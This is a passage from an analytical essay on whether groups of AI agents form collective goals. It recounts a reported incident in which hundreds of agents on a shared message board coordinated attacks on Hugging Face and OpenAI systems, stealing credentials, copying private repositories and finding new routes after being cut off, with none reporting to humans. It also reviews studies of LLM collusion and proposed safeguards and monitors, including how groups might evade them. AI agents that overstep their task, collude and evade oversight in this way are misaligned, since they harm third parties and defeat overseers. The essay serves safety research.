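These sacrifices are weaker evidence for the second description than they first appear, because most of the volunteers thought they had little to lose. Many believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, because they had already seen a flag they hadn't earned. The agent with the large budget described its own prospects as perhaps already near zero. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 1% chance of passing, and expects its experiment to raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up 0.01 expected passes and adds three for the others, so it would volunteer if it valued another agent's pass at just over 1/300 of its own. Slight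 concern for other agents, combined with a mistaken belief about the scorer, therefore explains the sacrifices without a group goal.

A proper test would change something and see whether the group responded as a single agent would, and two events came close to this. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why. Activity directed at Hugging Face dropped sharply. On July 13, Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents. At least one of them told the board that its line of work was dead, and others decided to wait. That day, other agents returned to OpenAI's software server and obtained administrator credentials for it. OpenAI says agents kept attacking its internal systems until July 19.

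A group that wants access should look for another route when someone blocks one, and this looks like an example. But the remaining agents still had unsolved tasks of their own, which would also have led them to look for another route. METR's investigation ended with the events of July 13, and its staff couldn't run new tests on the internal model because OpenAI had shut it down. It therefore remains unclear whether the group wanted access or each agent was just pursuing its own task, although the first explanation is simpler and seems to leave nothing important unexplained.

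It is much clearer that the agents coordinated. METR thinks they reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The agents began as a population in a shared environment and came to resemble an orchestrated team, with a few members giving many of the orders. The main coordinating agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it.

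The coordination often failed too. The agents had conventions for claiming, pausing and vetoing work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Another asked everyone to hold, then found that somebody had overwritten its work anyway. One agent's programs kept blocking a queue that others needed, and OpenAI quotes a complaint that it ignored requests to stop. After a case of mistaken identity, 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signature it hadn't checked. When the conventions worked, they could restrain the group. An agent that had gained access to somebody's email account asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied.

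### Why nobody broke ranks

Almost all of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion held on the public board. The agents had the same training history and similar objectives, they acted repeatedly where others could see them, and the board made it common knowledge that everyone was cheating. The large number of agents should have made collusion harder, but a larger group has that effect only if a single refusal can ruin the plan. METR found one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, which made no difference to the others.

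No agent in METR's transcripts tried to report the attack to a human, though doing so could have made a difference. Only three to six considered it. Some of them thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1% chance of reporting, the probability that none would report is about 6 in a million. Either the chance was far below 1% for each agent, or their decisions weren't independent. Both are plausible for copies of one model. Drexler's proposal relies on critics whose job is to find faults in other systems' work, and none of these agents had that job.

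The tasks were also nominally bounded, since each agent had one program to break into and a limited budget. But some budgets lasted for days, which left time to gather things that take time to become useful. The board weakened the limit further, because other agents could use what one agent had gathered after it stopped. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the main coordinator. Shah's worry about trained systems with access to external memory concerned a single system that plans as it runs, whereas a whole population shared the memory on the board.

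### What the agents gathered

The agents also accumulated access and data in this incident. By OpenAI's count, they found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users, ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and copied four private code repositories. They posted the credentials on the board for everyone, and the credentials remained there after the agent that found them had finished.

This matches fairly well what *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds* predicted about communication and shareable resources. Within five days, the agents had built conventions for sending files, private mailboxes and signed messages, and had collected credentials. The essay's filter also seems to have worked. Agents with identical tasks formed small teams, while the projects that drew hundreds of agents with different tasks were about the scorer, which mattered to everyone.

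But the crowd was less varied than the one the essay describes, since all the agents were trying to pass the same kind of test. Their goals also didn't conflict. One agent's success did not harm the others, so none of them lost anything by sharing a discovery. METR noticed no free-riding and very few explicit trades. The nine agents that rent computing time, by contrast, bid against each other. So the incident is better evidence about large groups of similar agents on similar tasks than about markets. Such groups are common in AI companies, and METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

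### When the resource runs out

Experiments in which agents share a limited resource have had quite different results. The best known, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, includes a scenario in which five language-model agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If less than 5 tons remain, the lake has collapsed. Two other scenarios, about grazing and pollution, have the same structure.

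Starting with a full lake, the agents can together catch 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If each takes 12 instead, the first month leaves 40 tons, which double to 80, and the second leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons but only 40 remain, so they empty the lake. They have caught 160 tons in total, compared with 600 over a year if each had taken 10 a month.

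Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and all but the most powerful failed to sustain the resource. Even the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of its runs. Agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by about 22% more. Agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. In most runs, the groups failed to coordinate. Their large early catches are a kind of accumulation, but each agent made its own decision, and a single agent in charge of the lake would have had no reason to empty it.

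These models are now old, and stronger ones are probably better at the arithmetic but not necessarily at restraint. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, put language models in a public goods game, in which everyone benefits from contributions to a common pot but each player does better by keeping its own money. Players could choose between a group that punished free-riders and one that didn't. Some ordinary models cooperated at high levels, but reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated much less. Being better at working out one's own advantage may make cooperation harder in this kind of game. In the ExploitGym incident, a capable model cooperated on a huge scale, but the agents had no shared resource to use up.

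### High prices without an agreement

Pricing algorithms can reach an outcome that is profitable for all of them without exchanging messages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each algorithm could see past prices and learned only from its own profit. The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0% at the competitive level to 100% at the monopoly level.

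With two algorithms, profits rose on average 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If each firm would earn $100 under competition and $200 under monopoly, each would earn about $185. The figure fell to 64% with three algorithms and 56% with four, so adding algorithms weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

A model that treats the two algorithms as a monopolist maximizing joint profit roughly predicts their usual prices, but it wrongly predicts how they respond to a price cut. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its own, and both prices then returned to the old level over several periods. A monopolist would have raised both prices again at once, because a price war only costs it money. The pair coordinated and accumulated profits because each algorithm had learned that undercutting the other doesn't pay.

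The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this, which makes the finding hard to apply to real markets. Language models start with far more knowledge. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. A manager could therefore write instructions that lead to higher prices without realizing it.

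*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) calls the general pattern "agentic alignment drift", meaning that agents that behave well individually come to collude through their interactions. It cites market experiments in which language-model agents divided up products among themselves without being told to. Each agent pursued the goal it had been given, so an audit of single agents would find nothing wrong. The paper proposes monitoring and sanctioning the interactions, which seems sensible for prices because the harm comes from how the agents respond to one another. "Drift" is slightly misleading, though, because the agents' own goals may not have changed.

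### Measuring coordination itself

Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tries to measure coordination directly, whereas the pricing studies infer it from its results. In a guessing game, each agent in a group picks a number, and the group tries to make the sum match a hidden target. The agents can't talk to each other, and they learn only whether their total was too high or too low.

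Identical agents can find this hard. Suppose ten agents are 40 below the target. If each raises its guess by 10, the total overshoots by 60. If each then lowers its guess by 10, they are 40 below again, and this can repeat forever. The group does better when its members respond differently to the same feedback. If four raise their guesses by 10 and six stay put, they hit the target.

Riedl used information theory to ask whether the agents' joint behaviour predicts what the group does next better than the agents' separate behaviour does. He compared three conditions:

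- In the control groups, the joint behaviour did carry extra information, but the agents showed little coordination towards the target.
- When he gave each agent a persona, the agents settled into stable and distinct roles.
- When he also told them to think about what the other agents might do, their roles complemented each other in ways that served the group's aim.

The first result shows that a group can have patterns that no member has by itself without being organised around anything, so measuring emergence is not enough to identify a goal. The third suggests that a line or two of instructions can make a collection of agents behave more like a team. However, the experimenter set the target, so the game measures how well a group pursues an aim it has been given, not whether it would arrive at one by itself.

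## What changes if a collective is treated as having goals?

To find out whether a group has an aim that nobody gave it, an overseer has to interfere with the group and watch how it responds. Suppose the operator of the computing market wants the nine agents' rentals to fall from 1,800 hours a month back to 900. If the group is a goal-bearer, pursuing computing time as one agent would, it should work around obstacles. If the rise is a tropism, produced by nine separate incentives, it should shrink when the operator removes those incentives. The rental receipts fit both explanations, so the operator needs interventions whose results would differ between the two cases.

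### Three probes

The operator could test for a group goal by blocking a route, for example by barring the dairy's agents, which rented 600 of December's 1,800 hours. The total rented afterwards would be a poor guide, because the price would fall without the dairy's bids and the other six agents would rent more for themselves. If the number of machines is fixed, the total could return to 1,800 without any agent aiming for it. The dairy's agents would look for another supplier, but their own targets are enough to explain that. If the bus operator's agents rented extra hours and ran the dairy's forecasts on them, that would be good evidence of a group goal only if they lost money and had no reason to expect a return. If they paid $2 an hour and charged the dairy $2.50, it could be ordinary trade.

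Replacing members seems a natural test for a collective goal, because a company usually keeps its strategy when its staff leave. But a tropism, like Critch's robust processes, also survives if the newcomers face the same incentives, so the replacements should have no use for extra computing. Suppose the dairy replaces its three agents with ones whose simple weekly tasks take only a few minutes of computing. If the nine agents have only separate targets, rentals should drop by nearly 600 hours, minus whatever the others add as the price falls. If the newcomers keep renting because of instructions in a shared contract or file, the aim belongs to the arrangement and not to the agents that left. The rentals could also continue because nobody cancelled a standing order. The operator can check by blocking the newcomers' usual supplier, since a leftover order wouldn't make them look for another.

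Raising the price of an hour can't distinguish the two descriptions, because nine separate agents and a single firm would both buy less. The operator needs to change what an hour costs each agent without changing what it costs the group. One way is to tax every hour by $1 and share the proceeds equally among the nine agents, whoever rented the hours. At a market price of $2, one more hour then costs the agent renting it about $2.89, because that agent gets back only a ninth of the tax, while the group's cost stays at $2.

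| Who decides | Tax on the extra hour | Share of that tax refunded to the decider | Cost of the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine agents separately | $1.00 | $0.11 | $2.89 |
| Three firms, each acting as one | $1.00 | $0.33 | $2.67 |
| All nine acting as one | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |

Under the refunded tax, nine separate agents should cut their rentals as if the price had risen by about 44%, while a group that pooled its money and acted as one agent would have no reason to cut them. The operator should also try the tax without a refund to learn how strongly rentals respond to price. If they don't respond even then, the refunded tax can't distinguish separate agents from a unified group.

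A capable group with a goal might recognise any of these probes and behave well until the probe ended. Resistance during a probe is therefore stronger evidence that the group has a goal than compliance is that it lacks one. The probes also require different powers. The market's operator can bar a customer or tax an hour, but only the firms' managers can replace their agents.

### Must the group really have goals?

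*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) explains the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which means treating something as if it had beliefs and goals and predicting its behaviour on that basis. Dennett counts anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system. A person qualifies, but the solar system does not, because physics predicts it better.

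This test settles cases that are otherwise disputed. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), some writers count even a thermostat as an agent, while others say it only behaves like one, and the dispute now extends to large language models. The paper is part of a research programme on "as-if" agency, which studies such systems whichever side is right. An overseer has a practical reason to do the same, because a system's behaviour is the same in either case. If someone opens a window in winter, the thermostat keeps the heating on longer, whether or not it truly has the goal of a warm room.

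List and Pettit require more than prediction, because they think an agent needs representations and motives of its own. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that many AI systems seem to qualify immediately, since List and Pettit's standard example is a simple robot. Each of the nine agents probably qualifies. To show that the nine together qualify, someone would have to find where the group stores its representation of the world and its goal. A shared forecast and a common budget would be candidates. According to List, disagreement among the members doesn't count against the group as long as treating it as an agent remains necessary to explain its overall behavior.

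A third position is that talk of group goals is a metaphor. On this view, "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for the intentions of managers, board members or shareholders. List replies that economists explain the behaviour of firms by treating them as rational agents, and political scientists do the same with states. If our best theories need a property, that gives us a provisional reason to think it is real. We have the same reason to believe in electromagnetic fields.

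His argument covers only groups that we can't explain otherwise. It excludes pedestrians on a street, and workers on strike, who act together and may share intentions but remain separate agents. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an evolutionary account, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. Such an account might explain much of the coordination between AI agents without assuming that they form a group agent.

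The standards "useful" and "indispensable" lead to different conclusions in borderline cases. Suppose the nine agents form a buyers' pool with a shared price forecast, a target for the monthly bill and a vote on every large order. The table compares this pool with the original market and with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

| Position | Nine separate bidders | Buyers' pool | The roughly 700 attackers |
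|---|---|---|---|
| Useful prediction is enough | No goal, unless a one-agent model predicts better than nine targets do | Has the goal of cheap computing, as far as that predicts its orders | Arguable, since one shared goal and many similar goals both predict most of the attack |
| The group needs its own representations and motives | No, because nothing stores a group forecast or target | Yes, for decisions about computing | Doubtful, since the message board stored shared knowledge but perhaps no aim beyond the agents' own |
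| Group goals are a metaphor | Nine targets | Nine targets and a contract | Many agents helping one another |

The operator could predict under all three positions that the pool will switch to a cheaper supplier if one appears. The positions differ more over where to intervene. Someone who accepts Dennett's test can bargain with the pool as one customer. On List and Pettit's account, it makes sense to inspect and change the pool's target and voting rule. Someone who thinks the pool's goal is a metaphor would deal with the three firms separately.

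Whether a collective is treated as having goals also matters for who is responsible when it causes harm. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that some organised groups can bear responsibility beyond that of their individual members. This could close "responsibility gaps", where a group causes a harm but its members' individual shares of the blame don't add up to it. He applies this only to groups that qualify as moral agents, which takes more than having goals. In his 2021 paper, he suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or somebody else has taken on the liability.

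Nine separate bidders don't form a group agent, so on List's account there is no additional agent to hold responsible for the crowded market. The operator can still charge for each hour, because charging doesn't require anyone to be at fault.

### Matching the remedy to the description

An operator who mistakes a collective's tendency for a goal will probably look for a ringleader. Suppose the operator finds that the printing works' pricing agent rents the most hours and has the firm remove it. The next week, the firm buys a similar agent because such agents earn the highest profits, and the rented hours rise again. Retraining all nine agents to follow their instructions more faithfully won't help either if they already follow them.

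Treating a group that has a shared goal as if it had none may be more dangerous than the opposite mistake. Suppose the nine agents do act as one, and the operator only caps each customer at 100 hours. The group could open accounts under new names, rent from a foreign supplier or persuade a tenth firm to lend its allowance. Each time the operator blocked one of these routes, the group would learn something about the next fix. The operator needs a way to stop the whole group, or to change its goal, before it finds another route.

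An overseer often won't know which description is right, so safeguards that work under both are especially valuable.

### Four layers of safeguards

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers behind the patchwork AGI hypothesis, list many candidate safeguards. They propose that AI agents trade with one another inside a controlled market. They expect no single safeguard to be sufficient, so they arrange theirs in four layers and hope that any layers that fail will do so for different reasons.

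| Layer | Examples | If the rise is a tropism | If the group has a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled connections to the outside world, taxes on harm to others, automatic halts, bonds that misbehaving agents forfeit | Taxes reach the cause, and halts limit the damage | Controlled connections work if they cover every route; taxes may only raise the group's costs |
| Baseline agent safety | Alignment, resistance to attack, a sandbox and an off switch for each agent | Little effect if each agent already does what its owner wants | Helps if well-aligned members refuse to take part |
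| Monitoring and oversight | Tracking of risk indicators, analysis of who works with whom, trained human overseers | Can detect the rise | Can detect it too, unless the group conceals it |
| Regulation | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international standards | Insurers can put a price on the harm, though blame is hard to assign | Liability could attach to the group, as it does to a company |

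One of these measures, described by Tomašev and colleagues, is a fee for adding entries to a database that many agents search. Near-duplicate entries make everyone's searches slower and less accurate, so the fee rises with a new entry's similarity to what is already there. This taxes a harm that would otherwise have no price, and the market for computing could do the same by raising the hourly charge when machines are in heavy demand. Charges like these would be well suited to dealing with a tropism.

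Automatic halts, or circuit breakers, depend less on the cause. They trigger on warning signs, such as a sudden jump in transactions between agents or one group's control of a resource. The response increases in steps, from higher charges or slower connections for a few agents to a pause of all non-essential activity. A rise from 900 to 1,800 hours over eleven months averages about 6.5% a month, so a breaker set to catch sudden jumps might never trip.

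Measures against monopoly could also miss the growth in total hours. Tomašev and colleagues want to stop any agent, owner or group from gaining an outsized amount of power or computing. In December the three firms held 33%, 28% and 39% of the hours, so none of them dominates, but the total has doubled. Limits on shares therefore can't replace a limit on the total, and they would catch the nine agents only if the overseer already counted them as one group.

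Off switches for individual agents have a similar gap. Tomašev and colleagues note that stopping one agent isn't enough if it has passed work to others, so the market also has to keep a record of every delegated task. That record is needed whether or not the collective is treated as having a goal, but a collective with a goal has a reason to delegate work without recording it.

Some researchers argue that a group of agents might be easier to govern than one AGI, since overseers can regulate visible transactions and don't have to align a mind they can't inspect. That seems right as long as the transactions stay inside the market where the agents trade. But the market is valuable only because its agents affect the outside world, and every connection that lets them do useful work could also let something harmful out. The researchers recommend that people approve consequential actions, but admit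 that a capable system might send more approval requests than people can check.

Competition could undermine the safeguards too. Safety checks take time and money, so safer agents may lose customers to careless ones. This selection can spread a harmful habit without anyone wanting it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that let safe agents charge more, though they accept that risks are often hard to estimate in advance. Powerful people or a group of agents could also gain by taking control of central enforcement.

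To detect a patchwork AGI, the paper proposes looking for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone. This test measures ability, so an overseer would still need something like the three probes to tell whether the group has a goal. The paper acknowledges that many of its measures have yet to be fully developed in practice, and it mainly calls for that work.

### A rulebook with fines

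Pierucci and colleagues responded to that call with *Institutional AI*, which changes the consequences of agents' actions rather than their motives. Its main component is a "governance graph", a published diagram of the statuses an agent can have and the events that move it between them. In one version, an agent can go from active to warned, fined and suspended, and can earn its way back. A program called the Oracle looks for violations in public data, and another, the Controller, applies the penalty set in the rulebook.

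A fine deters collusion when

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, S is the size of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If colluding adds $500 in profit and the Oracle penalizes a quarter of violations, the penalty has to be at least $2,000.

In a companion experiment, Pierucci and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated market. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce, and the price of each good fell as its output rose. Left alone, the firms often divided the market by each specialising in one good. In 90 runs per condition, severe collusion occurred in 45 runs without rules, 40 with a written ban in the agents' instructions, and 5 under the rulebook with fines. In two of the six pairings of models, average collusion was higher with the ban than without any rules.

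The experiment comes close to running two of the probes. The researchers paired copies of one model in some runs and models from different companies in others. Without rules, the mixed pairs averaged 3.2 on a collusion scale from 0 to 4, against 3.0 for the identical pairs. Collusion changed little with the members but a lot with the incentive, as one would expect of a tropism. But two firms with a joint goal of high profits would also collude less once fines outweighed the gain. A fine whose proceeds went back to the pair would have been a better test of whether the pair shared that goal.

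The experiment's result is less impressive than it looks. There were only two firms, and they couldn't talk to each other. The researchers graded collusion using concentration and specialisation, which were also among the Oracle's warning signs, so the agents may have learned to look competitive on those measures. Fines accounted for part of the roughly 16% fall in total profits. The agents received 427 fines under the rulebook over the 90 runs, so they often broke the rules despite knowing the penalties.

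The fines are also designed for one agent at a time. *Institutional AI* proves that no agent has a reason to break the rules alone if the penalty exceeds the most any single agent could gain that way. A group that acts together can get round this. Suppose one of the nine agents could use a false name to get cheap hours that are worth $100 to each of them. If the chance of being caught is 50% and the fine is $300, the expected fine is $150, so the agent wouldn't do it alone. But if the other eight each pay it $10, it expects to gain $30, and each of them gains $90. The fine would have to exceed $1,800 for the group as a whole to expect a loss.

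Pierucci and colleagues have reason to worry about this, since they themselves warn that coalitions of agents can form new goals. That possibility also weakens their claim that checking a rulebook is easier than checking the agents. Nine agents form 36 pairs, while the rulebook needs checking only once however many agents join. But the penalty has to outweigh the joint gain of any group that can organise itself, and nine agents can form 502 groups of two or more. That gain may well grow as more agents join.

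The two proposals also differ on secrecy. *Institutional AI* publishes its rules because agents can respond to a penalty only if they know about it. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of monitoring, because capable agents will keep just below any limit they can see. In the experiment, for example, the rulebook granted relief from fines only if concentration fell to 0.65 or lower, on a scale where 0.5 is an equal split between two firms and 1 is a monopoly. Two firms that divided each good 77 to 23 would meet that condition while still giving each other most of a market. An overseer could publish the penalties but conceal the exact triggers, as tax authorities do with audits. Separate agents would then have reason to stay well below the limit, and a group that tested it together would be penalized for each attempt.
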